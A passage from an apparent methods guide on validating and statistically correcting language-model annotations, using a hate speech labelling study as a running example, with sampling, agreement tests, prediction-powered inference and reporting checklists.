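Publishing the principles doesn't show how the judge applies them. Words like "wise" and "ethical" leave at least as much to the model's interpretation as an undefined label like "hateful". Anthropic says that publishing its constitution helps people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended, but acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. The new constitution relies more on explanations and judgment than on fixed rules. Anthropic expects this to work better in unfamiliar situations, but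 accepts that specific rules can be more transparent and easier to test. To check whether a judge applies a broad principle fairly, an outsider would need to see a sample of the comparisons it labelled, which the published text doesn't include.

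## Validating machine labels against human judgments

Researchers can estimate how often an annotator model errs by having people label a sample of the same texts. In *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023) argued that every new task needs this check, because a model that does well on one dataset may do badly on the next, and they expected this to remain true as models improved. Many researchers have skipped this check. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on machine labelling in the social sciences and found that a large share recommended it without rigorous validation. Only eight advised against it, and only four raised the concern that wrong labels could change a study's statistical conclusions.

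### Drawing the sample and labelling it

The hate speech team would start by settling on a codebook and prompt. It can try different wordings on one set of posts, but it needs a fresh set for the final check. Suppose it tests ten prompts on the same 100 posts, and each prompt would be 85% accurate in the long run. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the ten would score about 90% by luck.

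The fresh set should be a random sample of the team's 100,000 posts. A public benchmark may contain different kinds of posts, and the model may have seen its labels in training. The sample must also include posts that the model left unmarked, since checking only the marked ones would reveal false alarms but not misses. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a review of research on text generation, used language models to discard irrelevant papers. Its two annotators checked 120 of the discarded papers, and both agreed with the decision on 117. This suggests that the models rarely discarded a relevant paper, but the sample could not show how many irrelevant papers they kept.

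In the same review, checking the model against people changed the study's design. The researchers also had a model extract detailed comparisons between machine and human scores from each paper. In a sample of 90 papers, people found an average of 13.86 such data points per paper and the model found 4.31, mainly because converting the PDFs to plain text had lost most of the tables. The model matched people 88.9% of the time on the simpler question of whether a paper had compared machine and human scores at all. The researchers therefore used the model for that question and people for the detailed extraction.

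At least three people should label each post, without seeing the machine label or one another's labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that people tend to adopt a model's suggestions. If a model misses 20 of 100 hateful posts and annotators who see its labels leave half of those errors uncorrected, the reference labels will include only 90 hateful posts. The model will then seem to have missed 10 of 90, or 11%, rather than 20%. Crowd workers may also consult a model on their own. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 33% to 46% of crowd workers used language models for their tasks.

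The team then measures agreement among the human annotators. If agreement is low, the team clarifies the codebook, as Nakamura and colleagues did, and draws a new sample. Once agreement is high enough, the team can use the majority label as the reference, while keeping each person's labels for later tests.

### How precisely a sample measures errors

The number of true cases in the sample limits how precisely the team can measure the miss rate. If 20% of posts are hateful, a random sample of 500 contains about 100 hateful ones. If the model misses 20 of those 100, the standard error of the miss rate is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 12% to 28%.

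| Posts in the sample | Prevalence | Hateful posts | Margin around a 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 | ±18 points |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | ±8 points |
| 500 | 5% | 25 | ±16 points |
| 2,000 | 20% | 400 | ±4 points |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100 | ±8 points |

The sample measures the false alarm rate more precisely because it contains 400 harmless posts. At a rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Even this small uncertainty can matter, because 2% of the roughly 80,000 harmless posts in the full collection is 1,600 posts.

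*Two Wrongs, No Right* suggests that 50 to 100 labelled texts can be enough to show whether a model would change a study's main claim, if the sample includes enough of each category. This is plausible when the model fails badly. Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets, and a check with 50 offensive tweets would have put its miss rate between about 61% and 85%. But a sample that small would not reliably reveal moderate differences between groups.

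Those differences often matter most. If a tenth of the posts concern immigration and 20% of those are hateful, a random sample of 500 contains about 50 immigration posts, about 10 of them hateful. The margin of error around a 20% miss rate for immigration posts would then be 25 percentage points. In an earlier example, false alarm rates of 15% and 5% created a false gap between immigration and sport. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in error rates, the team would need about 140 harmless posts on each topic, or about 175 posts per topic if 20% are hateful.

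A random sample would have to contain 1,750 posts to include 175 about immigration, so it is cheaper to draw extra posts on the topics that the study compares. The team must then weight the results to match the full collection. If half the sample concerns immigration, the unweighted false alarm rate is 10%. With immigration making up a tenth of the collection and hateful posts equally common on both topics, the correct figure is 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5%, or 6%. (The next section explains how to use the same sample to correct estimates.)

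### Tests aimed at value bias

Error rates by topic can reveal a lean but not its cause. To isolate the effect of a name, the team can swap one group, party or country for another, as in the experiment with Austrian party names. This works only if the correct label stays the same after the swap. For example, if the codebook protects religion but not political views, the team could swap "Muslims" for "Christians" but not for "woke people".

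Suppose the team makes 200 pairs of posts this way and the model labels the two versions differently in 24 pairs, marking only the version about Muslims as hateful in 20 and only the version about Christians in 4. Noise between runs would also change some labels, but about equally in both directions, so it would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 650 tests. The name therefore almost certainly affects the labels, by about 8 percentage points on average. The cause could be something other than a preference, as in the Austrian experiment, but if the codebook gives both versions the same label, the shift is an error whatever its cause.

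The team can also run models from different developers on the whole collection and compare their results by topic. *Two Wrongs, No Right* recommends comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt before drawing conclusions about prevalence. If an American and a Chinese model mark similar shares of posts as hostile on most topics but differ by 15 points on Taiwan, the team should have people label more of the Taiwan posts. The comparison alone would not show which model was wrong, or reveal a bias that both models share.

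Researchers can find out whose judgments a model reproduces by recruiting annotators with opposing views. Suppose three liberals and three conservatives label 300 posts about immigration. The liberal and conservative majorities agree on 240 posts, and the model matches them on 228 of these. On the other 60, the model matches the liberal majority 45 times and the conservative majority 15 times. Overall, it matches the liberals on 91% of posts and the conservatives on 81%. Either figure could look acceptable on its own, even though the model gives the liberal label on three quarters of the disputed posts.

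This still would not prove that the model is biased relative to the codebook, because the liberals may simply have followed the codebook more closely. Someone would have to check the 60 disputed posts against it. If the rules support the conservatives' labels on most of them, the model's errors lean liberal. If the rules leave most of them open, the team needs to decide what it means by "hateful".

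### The alternative annotator test

No accuracy or F1 score is generally accepted as high enough to replace human annotators. Human annotators wouldn't score perfectly either, since they also disagree with the majority. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with individual annotators. Their test requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts, and works as follows:

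1. Leave out one annotator, say Ann. For each post, count how many of the other annotators gave the same label as the model and how many gave the same label as Ann.
2. Calculate the share of posts on which the model matched the others at least as well as Ann did, and the share on which Ann matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than Ann's share minus a margin, ε, that reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
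4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 posts the model matches the other annotators better than Ann 6 times, Ann does better 9 times, and they tie on 85. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 91% and Ann's is 94%. With a margin of 0.15, the model's share only has to be significantly above 79%, and the model wins (p = 0.001). With a margin of 0.1, it narrowly loses after the correction. The model can therefore win even though Ann matched the others slightly more often, because the margin allows for somewhat worse labels in return for the saving.

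Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models and ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets, but the results depended heavily on the task. On skin lesion images, for example, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The basic test can pass a poor model when one label is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 posts are hateful and three annotators label every post correctly. A model that never marks anything as hateful ties with each annotator on 95 posts, so its share is 95% and theirs is 100%. It passes with any of the recommended margins even though it misses every hateful post. A similar problem occurred with summaries that experts rated for consistency. The experts gave the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral 7B, which also gave it very often, far outscored more capable models. Calderon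 and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. In the example, the five hateful posts together would count as much as the 95 harmless ones, so the model's share would drop to 50% and it would fail.

Their test also requires the same people to label all or most of the sample, which is often impractical with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor from an overlapping team, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of texts and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the machine label. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, the mixed panel's disagreement is no more than 10% higher than the all-human panel's. For example, if the all-human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's disagreement may be as high as 0.44, which is an alpha of 0.56.

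Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With their standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each case raised this to 47%. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a hate speech dataset with the standard prompt. About 100 texts were often enough for a model to pass. One image dataset had known correct labels, so they could check the test itself. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

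Both tests favor models that agree with the majority. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views and found that a model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. They therefore suggest also running the test within each group, and did so with 350 chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, using 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Four models had passed on the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and both versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx annotators.

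This doesn't prove that the three models had values that conflicted with those annotators' values. A model fails the test unless the data show that it is good enough, so it can fail just because a group has few or inconsistent labels. Agreement in the whole pool was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using their test. The groups were demographic, so the result isn't direct evidence about political views, though a team could run the same test on groups of liberals and conservatives.

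Neither test can replace error rates by topic. The model in an earlier example labeled three times as many immigration posts hateful as people did, but it could well pass both tests because its overall agreement with people was normal.

### How far to trust the human labels

Even occasional human mistakes can make a good model look poor. Suppose 100 of 500 posts are hateful, and one person labels 5% of each kind wrongly. That person marks 115 posts as hateful, but 20 of them are harmless. A perfect model would leave those 20 unmarked, so it would seem to miss 20 of 115 hateful posts, or 17%. If the reference labels instead come from the majority vote of three such people, the apparent miss rate falls to about 3%, but only if their mistakes are unrelated.

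People may also lack a settled view of what they are labelling. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make this argument about the human judgments that developers use to train chatbots. They point to decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. In two datasets of human judgments about AI, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

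This is strong evidence that the human standard can depend on who counts as a reliable annotator, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels were right. An inconsistent annotator may have been inattentive, or may have thought hard about a question with good arguments on both sides. Some verdicts were also probably close enough that removing a few people could reverse them.

Annotators can each be consistent and still measure different things. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. A clearer codebook fixes this, whereas repeating some posts in a later session can reveal unstable answers. The team should decide in advance how much inconsistency disqualifies an annotator, or it might be tempted to drop the people who disagree most with the model.

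If the goal is to apply a codebook, the human label shouldn't automatically be treated as correct when it differs from the machine label. It is better to have an expert read the disputed posts without knowing which label came from the model. Suppose the two differ on 60 of 500 posts, and the expert finds that the model was wrong on 30, the people were wrong on 15, and the codebook doesn't settle the other 15. The model's known error rate is then between 6% and 9%, depending on the unsettled posts, rather than the 12% it would be if every disagreement counted as a model error. To find errors that the people and the model share, the expert would also need to read some posts on which they agreed.

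Human labels have more authority when the study measures people's reactions. If a team wants to know how many women find a comment toxic, women's answers take precedence over any codebook.

### When a model predicts a group's view better than people do

A few human labels may be a worse guide than a model's prediction, even when the question is how people react. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 120 online comments that at least 50 people from each target group had judged as toxic or not. They asked models and separate human annotators to predict what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. The models' predictions were closer to the group's average than individual annotators' predictions, including those from members of the group. For women's views, one model prediction was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

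A model can do as well as four women and still be far off, because a few yes-or-no answers give a poor estimate of a percentage. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, one woman's answer gives an estimate of either 0% or 100%. The average of four answers has a typical error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 4), or 24 points, and the average of 50 has a typical error of 7 points. The model's main advantage in this study was that its predictions varied little. Asking it again removes little of its remaining error, while asking more women keeps improving the estimate.

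The models also did worse for more specific or less common groups. On safety ratings of chatbot conversations, the model that Amin and colleagues examined made larger errors as the target group became narrower, and its errors were larger for Black than for white annotators. People were significantly better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Letting a model reason before it answered sometimes made its predictions worse. Its reasoning tended to drift from estimating how many people would find a comment toxic to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

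A model's prediction of a large group's average view may therefore be the better choice for a study that can collect only two or three human labels per text. But Amin and colleagues could show this only by comparing the predictions with dozens of human labels per comment, and a team studying a new topic or group would need to make a similar comparison on at least a sample. Predicting the average view well also doesn't show that a model can follow a codebook, which may differ from that view by design.

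### Validation without human labels

Hansen proposes a way to check machine labels when reliable human ones are unavailable. The idea is that a good label should help a model write a text similar to the original. Suppose the model labels a news report "negative". The researcher gives the model a broad description of the report's subject, length and style, and has it write 100 reports with negative sentiment. A separate program scores how similar the new reports are to the original. The label fails if the original resembles the new reports much less than they resemble one another.

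Two further conditions guard against circular reasoning. When the model labels texts it has just written, it should give the intended label at least 90% of the time. Texts written for different labels must be clearly distinguishable.

The method seems useful for finding vague categories. When Hansen had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate five financial passages as positive, neutral or negative, all five labels passed. On a five-step scale, the model rated two of the passages "mostly negative". Both ratings failed because when the model wrote texts to fit that label, it gave them the same label only 5% to 7% of the time. A human annotator might also have trouble telling "negative" from "mostly negative".

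Hansen also tried the method on sentences from financial news that people had already labelled. Where the human annotators had all agreed, 82% of the machine labels passed, and 92% matched the human label. Where the annotators had often disagreed, 68% passed and 65% matched. Some labels passed even though people had chosen a different one. Hansen suggests that the model's label here may reflect a meaning for investors that people missed. That is possible, but a pass shows only that the model's labelling and writing are consistent with each other.

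For the same reason, the method is unlikely to detect values that the labeller and the checker share. Suppose the codebook exempts arguments about policy, but a model treats any argument for stricter border rules as hateful and labels a post "hateful" for making one. When the researcher requests hateful posts about immigration, the model writes more arguments for stricter rules, which resemble the original post, and labels them "hateful" too. When the researcher requests harmless posts, it writes arguments for welcoming migrants, which are easy to tell apart from the others, so the incorrect label passes every test.

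Hansen acknowledges that errors in labelling and writing could cancel out, but considers this highly unlikely because both would have to go wrong in exactly opposite ways. However, a single mistaken idea of hatefulness can shape both the labels and the new texts, so no coincidence is needed. Hansen defends using the same model for both jobs because it draws on the same learned representations, but this also makes it likely to bring the same values to both. Having another developer's model write the texts could expose a bias that the two models don't share. A more basic obstacle for the hate speech team, which Hansen also mentions, is that a model that recognises hate speech may refuse to write it.

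## Correcting estimates with a small human-labelled sample

The random sample that a team uses to check its machine labels can also correct the numbers it computes from them. In the earlier comparison of posts about immigration and sport, the model's labels put the share of hateful immigration posts at 28% when the true share was 20%. The team can correct that figure by using a few hundred human labels to estimate how far off the model's labels are on average, without finding out which of the 10,000 posts the model got wrong.

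### The correction and its precision

The team takes the average of all the machine labels and adds the average difference between human and machine labels in the sample:

corrected estimate = average machine label in the collection + average of (human label − machine label) in the sample

Suppose people label 500 of the immigration posts, drawn at random. A typical sample has 100 hateful posts, of which the model missed 20, and 400 harmless posts, of which it marked 60 as hateful. The human label minus the model's label is +1 for each miss, −1 for each false alarm and 0 for every other post, so the average difference is (20 − 60) / 500, or −8 points. This correction lowers the model's estimate from 28% to 20%.

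Any single sample will be a little off. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate in terms of the model's error rates. When the model has labelled the whole collection, it comes to

standard error² = (πm + (1 − π)f − b²) / n

where π is the true prevalence, m the miss rate, f the false alarm rate, b the model's bias and n the number of human labels. Here that is (0.04 + 0.12 − 0.0064) / 500, for a standard error of 1.75 points. But the team could also have ignored the model and counted the hateful posts among the 500, which gives a standard error of 1.79 points. Ten thousand machine labels have bought almost nothing, because the model gets 16% of the posts wrong and the differences vary nearly as much as the human labels do.

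The team can do better by trusting the machine labels less. With a weight λ on them, the formula becomes

corrected estimate = average human label in the sample + λ × (average machine label in the collection − average machine label in the sample)

A λ of 1 gives the first formula again. The part in brackets adjusts for an unlucky draw. If the model marked 30% of the sample but only 28% of the collection, the sample probably has slightly too many hateful posts, so the estimate should come down a little. The size of the adjustment depends on how much more often marked posts are hateful than unmarked ones. In the typical sample, 80 of the 140 posts that the model marked are hateful (57%), as are 20 of the 360 that it didn't mark (6%). The best λ is the difference between those two shares, about 0.52.

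| How the team uses 500 human labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.79 points |
| Machine labels at full weight | 1.75 points |
| Machine labels at a weight of 0.52 | 1.46 points |
| Coin flips in place of machine labels, at full weight | 2.86 points |

Reaching 1.46 points with human labels alone would take about 750 of them, so the 10,000 machine labels replace about 250 human ones. At the prices used earlier, $21 of bare labels from Claude Sonnet 5.5 would replace $250 of work by three coders. Labelling more immigration posts by machine would add very little, since the human sample now limits the precision. With the best weight, n human labels give the same precision as n / (1 − r²) human labels used alone, where r is the correlation between human and machine labels. Here r is 0.58. If it were 0.9, the 500 human labels would be equivalent to about 2,600.

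All four estimates in the table average 20%, even the one that uses coin flips. A coin would mark half the posts, the average difference in the sample would be about −30 points, and 50 − 30 is 20. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains why. The average machine label has the same expected value in a random sample as in the whole collection, so the model's bias cancels out. The human sample makes the estimate unbiased, and the machine labels can add only precision.

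### Correcting a comparison

A team that compares groups has to correct each group separately. With 500 human labels per topic, the estimate for immigration falls from 28% to 20% and the one for sport stays at 20%, so the false gap disappears. If the team instead applied a single correction to both topics, it would subtract 4 points from each, and the gap would still be 8 points.

Correcting with the model's overall error rates would be even worse. This older method subtracts the false alarm rate from the estimate and divides by 1 − m − f. Across both topics the false alarm rate (f) is 10% and the miss rate (m) is 20%, so 28% and 20% become 25.7% and 14.3%, and the false gap grows from 8 points to more than 11. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports a similar failure with toxicity labels in online conversations, where correcting for validated error rates did not fix the bias. It recommends drawing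 the human sample so that it covers the parts of a conversation being compared, and basing the reported result on the human labels.

Correction also widens the intervals. With the best weight for each topic, the standard error of the gap rises from 0.6 points to about 1.9. The team would no longer announce a gap that doesn't exist, but it would find a real gap of 3 points significant only about a third of the time.

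### Two general methods

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general method. They call the correction the "rectifier" and note that survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages. Their version treats the collection as a sample from a wider population. In the example, the added uncertainty would raise the standard error at full weight from 1.75 to 1.81 points, slightly worse than with human labels alone. A follow-up, *PPI++* (2023), addresses this by tuning the weight.

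The method also works for medians and regression coefficients. For each explanatory variable, a logistic regression multiplies the variable's value for each text by the gap between the label and the predicted probability, then adds up the results. It picks the coefficients that make each of these sums zero. Errors in the machine labels shift the sums, so the method uses the human-labelled sample to estimate the shift and removes it before solving for the coefficients. If a variable is 1 for immigration posts and 0 for sport, only errors on immigration posts affect its sum, so the regression automatically corrects the two topics separately.

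Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume that the model is accurate, but its basic form makes two assumptions about the data. The first is that the human-labelled texts come from the same population as the rest. A correction measured on last year's posts could be wrong for this year's. The second is that the model is independent of the labelled sample, which a team can easily violate by improving its prompt on the same 500 posts. If the tuned prompt overstated prevalence by 5 points on those posts and by 8 elsewhere, the corrected estimate would be 23%, which is 3 points too high.

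Tuning the weight on the sample has a milder version of the same risk. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, but in practice teams estimate the weight from their data. In experiments on galaxies and protein structures in *No Free Lunch* (2025), intervals whose weight came from the same small sample contained the true value less often than intervals from human labels alone. Splitting the sample and using each half to set the weight for the other largely avoided this problem.

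Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for social scientists, gives every text a new label that the researcher can put straight into a regression. It takes three steps:

1. Using the human-labelled texts, train a small model to predict the human label from the machine label and anything else known about the text, such as its topic or author. The texts are split into groups, and the predictions for each group come from a model trained on the others.
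2. Give each text the predicted value. If people labelled the text, add (human label − prediction) / (the text's chance of being in the sample).
3. Run the regression on these values.

In the example, a post that the model marked gets a prediction of 0.57. Each post had a 500 in 10,000 chance of being in the sample, so each human-labelled post stands for 20. If people found the marked post hateful, its value is roughly 9, and if they found it harmless, roughly −11. These values are meaningless for a single post, but their average is right even when the predictions are poor. The small model also replaces the weight, since its predictions of 0.57 and 0.06 already account for how well a mark predicts the human label.

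The guarantee holds only if the researcher knows each text's chance of being selected for human labelling and that chance is never zero. This is easy to arrange when the whole collection exists from the start, but impossible when the texts to be studied don't exist yet at the time of labelling.

A label alone doesn't show whether the model was 51% or 99% sure. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probabilities can make the intervals in corrected regressions noticeably narrower.

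### How well the corrections work

Egami and colleagues tested their method on 18 datasets. On 17 of them, they estimated how common each category was by combining 100 human labels with machine labels from Flan-UL2, an early open model. The table shows the typical error in percentage points for four of the tasks.

| Task | Machine accuracy | Machine labels alone | Human labels alone | Corrected |
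|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The correction helped little where the model was bad and somewhat more where it was decent. For misinformation, 100 human labels with the correction gave about as much precision as 135 without it. On emotion, the uncorrected labels came closest to the truth, but their 95% intervals contained it only 67% of the time, and a researcher wouldn't have known that this was the task where they happened to do well. The corrected intervals contained the truth about 94% to 96% of the time on all four tasks. In a regression on bills in the US Congress, the correction cut the typical error by 14% compared with human labels alone, and by 31% when GPT-3's prompt included five examples.

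Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods directly in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. They ran logistic regressions on four datasets with labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, and measured how close each method came to the result from human labels on every text. On average, both methods came closer to that result than a small human sample alone, and design-based supervised learning usually came closest. But on a dataset about misinformation, design-based supervised learning did worse than human labels alone at every sample size. The researchers could not find the reason, though they leave open the possibility that dividing by small selection probabilities makes the estimates unstable. With fewer than 200 human labels, the corrections were too unstable to test.

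Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies on their 37 labelling tasks, combining three ways of choosing texts for people to label, three ways of using those labels, and three ways of choosing the annotator model. When they only replaced some machine labels with human ones, 30% to 38% of the comparisons with no real difference still came out significant. Confidence-driven inference, a correction that has people label the texts the model is most likely to have mislabelled, brought that rate down to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably.

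However, the corrections missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture did. Baumann and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable, and the arithmetic supports them. With 100 human labels and a prevalence of 20%, the standard error from human labels alone is 4 percentage points, too large to detect most differences between groups. The uncorrected mixture treated the machine labels as correct, which led it to find more real effects but also false ones. The researchers suggest the mixture for studies where missing an effect is worse than reporting a false one, but a method that finds an effect in a third of the cases where none exists is hard to recommend for any finding that others will rely on.

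They also found that 1,000 human labels without a model gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, about 20%. Under the formula, machine labels can't reduce precision if the team knows the best weight for them, but a weight or a prediction model learned from a small sample adds noise. The test also rather favoured human labels because the datasets were small. In some of them, the 1,000 labels covered up to 70% of the texts, which left the model little to contribute. A team with 100,000 posts and a current model has more to gain, but it should also compute the estimate from human labels alone and check whether the correction narrows the interval.

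### Choosing which texts people label

A random sample uses many human labels on posts that the model gets right. The team can instead sample some kinds of post at a higher rate and correct for this by weighting. They should sample most heavily where the human label is hardest to predict. Among the immigration posts, 57% of the marked ones are hateful, compared with only 6% of the unmarked ones, so the marked posts' labels are harder to predict. Marked posts make up 28% of the collection but should get about 46% of the human labels, which lowers the standard error from 1.46 to 1.36 points.

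Every post must still have some chance of being selected. If people labelled only the posts on which the model was least confident, they would miss its confident errors, and no weighting could correct for them.

Another difficulty is knowing when to stop collecting human labels. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the team fixed the number of labels in advance. If the team checks the result after every batch and stops once it looks significant, a false finding becomes more likely. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents intervals that avoid this problem. With 95% probability, the true value stays inside the interval throughout the project, so the team can stop whenever it likes. After the first 30 or so human labels, the method estimates which texts have unpredictable human labels and sends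 more of those to people.

On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to get an interval 10 points wide, and the best competing method needed about 1,100. But being able to stop at any time requires more labels. A team that fixes its sample size in advance can get an ordinary interval of that width from at most about 385 random human labels, without using a model. The method therefore makes most sense when texts keep arriving and the team can't plan how many labels it will need.

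In a simulation by Gao and colleagues, using disagreement among models to choose which texts people should label was markedly worse than choosing at random. Although Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagree most on texts that divide people, models can also agree on a wrong answer or disagree for reasons unrelated to how people would label the text. Results may differ on real texts, so the simulation doesn't rule out the approach.

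### Averaging several models

Averaging several models (an ensemble), like taking a majority vote, does not remove the errors they share. Suppose a shared bias makes every model overstate prevalence by 6 points, and each model also has its own error of typically 4 points in either direction. One model's estimate is typically off by √(6² + 4²), or 7.2 points. Averaging four models reduces this to 6.3 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 6.0.

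*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* makes the same distinction between instability and bias. Its protocol averages over prompts, repeated runs and models to make labels more stable, and leaves the remaining bias to methods that use human labels. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Weidmann and colleagues in which an ensemble did not sufficiently correct the models' bias, but a pair of models with opposite biases gave better results. Researchers need human labels to choose such a pair.

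Averaging is more useful as a step before the correction. If the average of several models' labels had a correlation of 0.7 with the human labels instead of 0.58, the 500 human labels in the example would be worth about 980 instead of 750. The corrected estimate would still be unbiased even if all the models erred in the same direction. Gao and colleagues tested this in simulations where all the models failed on the same 8% of items. The intervals remained valid because people labelled randomly selected texts.

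### When a text has no single correct label

All these corrections assume that each text has one correct label, which people can supply. When some texts have more than one reasonable label, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as 0, and the upper end counts them all as 1. If 150 of 1,000 posts are clearly hateful and 100 are ambiguous, prevalence is between 15% and 25%.

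People need to judge only a random sample of the texts for ambiguity. Disagreement among models gives a rough indication of which other texts are ambiguous, and the same kind of correction adjusts it to match the human judgments. Missing an ambiguous text can make the range too narrow, so the researchers advise calling a text ambiguous whenever a reasonable alternative label can't be ruled out.

The range for a comparison between groups can be very wide. Suppose 20% of one group's posts and 15% of another's are clearly hateful, and a further 10% of each group's posts are ambiguous. The gap could be anywhere from −5 points (20 − 25) to 15 points (30 − 15), so even its direction is uncertain.

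Nakamura and colleagues re-examined the UN speeches on climate change. The original study argued that the permanent members of the Security Council gain from presenting climate change as a security threat, while small island states may resist this because it would reduce their control of the agenda. Labels from seven open models gave fairly precise estimates, both before and after correction with design-based supervised learning. But when the researchers allowed for ambiguous passages, reasonable choices about how to label them could reverse the sign of the estimated coefficient.

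The range is a worst case. A coder would reach its ends only by resolving the doubtful passages one way for some countries and the opposite way for others, which would not normally happen under a consistent rule. Sensible codebooks would probably produce a narrower range. Still, an ordinary confidence interval omits this uncertainty, and more human labels would not reduce it.

### Whose judgments the correction reproduces

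A correction moves the estimate towards the result the human annotators would have produced if they had labelled the whole collection. Suppose the three people who label the immigration posts share a broad idea of hatefulness, and their majority marks as hateful 5% of the posts that the codebook treats as harmless. Those harmless posts make up 80% of the collection, so this adds 0.05 × 0.80, or 4 percentage points, and raises the corrected estimate from 20% to 24%. Having the same people label more posts would only narrow the interval around 24%. Egami and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to such errors in the human labels.

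If three people label the sample, their views can shape the estimate for a million posts, so the team should choose them as carefully as it chooses the model.

A team that wants to learn how different people see the posts can replace the single figure with one for each group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) computes a corrected estimate for each demographic group of annotators. It begins with randomly chosen annotators, then collects more labels from the groups whose judgments the model predicts worst. The estimates for the same posts might be 24% for women and 18% for men, and both could be correct measures of what each group finds hateful. Separate figures would not tell a team how many posts break its codebook. For that, the team would need reference labels from people who apply the codebook as written. The codebook would also need to cover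 the cases that matter, because correcting the estimate cannot supply a missing rule.

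## What to report about machine labels

To judge a study that uses machine labels, a reader needs to know how the team produced them, how often they were wrong, and whether the errors could explain the result. To repeat the study, the reader also needs the labels or a model that can reproduce them. The table lists what the hate speech team should report.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
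|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates of use | One product name can cover several versions that label differently |
| Full codebook and prompt | Shows which rules the model received, such as whether immigration status counts as national origin |
| Settings and how the team accessed the model | Both can change the labels |
| Refusals and unreadable answers, by topic | Dropping them can remove the most hateful posts |
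| Every model and prompt tried | Shows whether the team could have picked a convenient result |
| Who the human annotators were and what they saw | Shows whose idea of hatefulness the reference labels follow |
| Agreement among them before they settled disputes | Shows how much the codebook leaves open |
| Misses and false alarms for each group, as counts | Shows whether errors could have created the difference between groups |
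| The result with another developer's model | Can expose a lean that the two models don't share |
| Estimates before and after correction, and the method | Lets the reader redo the correction |

In *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, seven models used the same codebook to judge whether messages had derailed customer service conversations. Their agreement with human annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.22 to 0.74, so a reader who knows only that "a language model" did the labelling can't tell how good the labels are.

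Even a few refusals can bias an estimate. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 immigration posts are hateful, and the model refuses to label 300 posts (3%), 270 of them hateful. If the team drops those 300 posts, it loses more than a tenth of the hateful posts, and estimated prevalence falls from 20% to 17.8% even if the model labels the rest perfectly.

Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every combination of model and prompt tested. The team should also say when it chose which combination to use. Choosing a prompt because its labels best match human labels on a separate set of posts is much safer than choosing one after seeing how it affects the comparison between topics.

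### When the model changes or disappears

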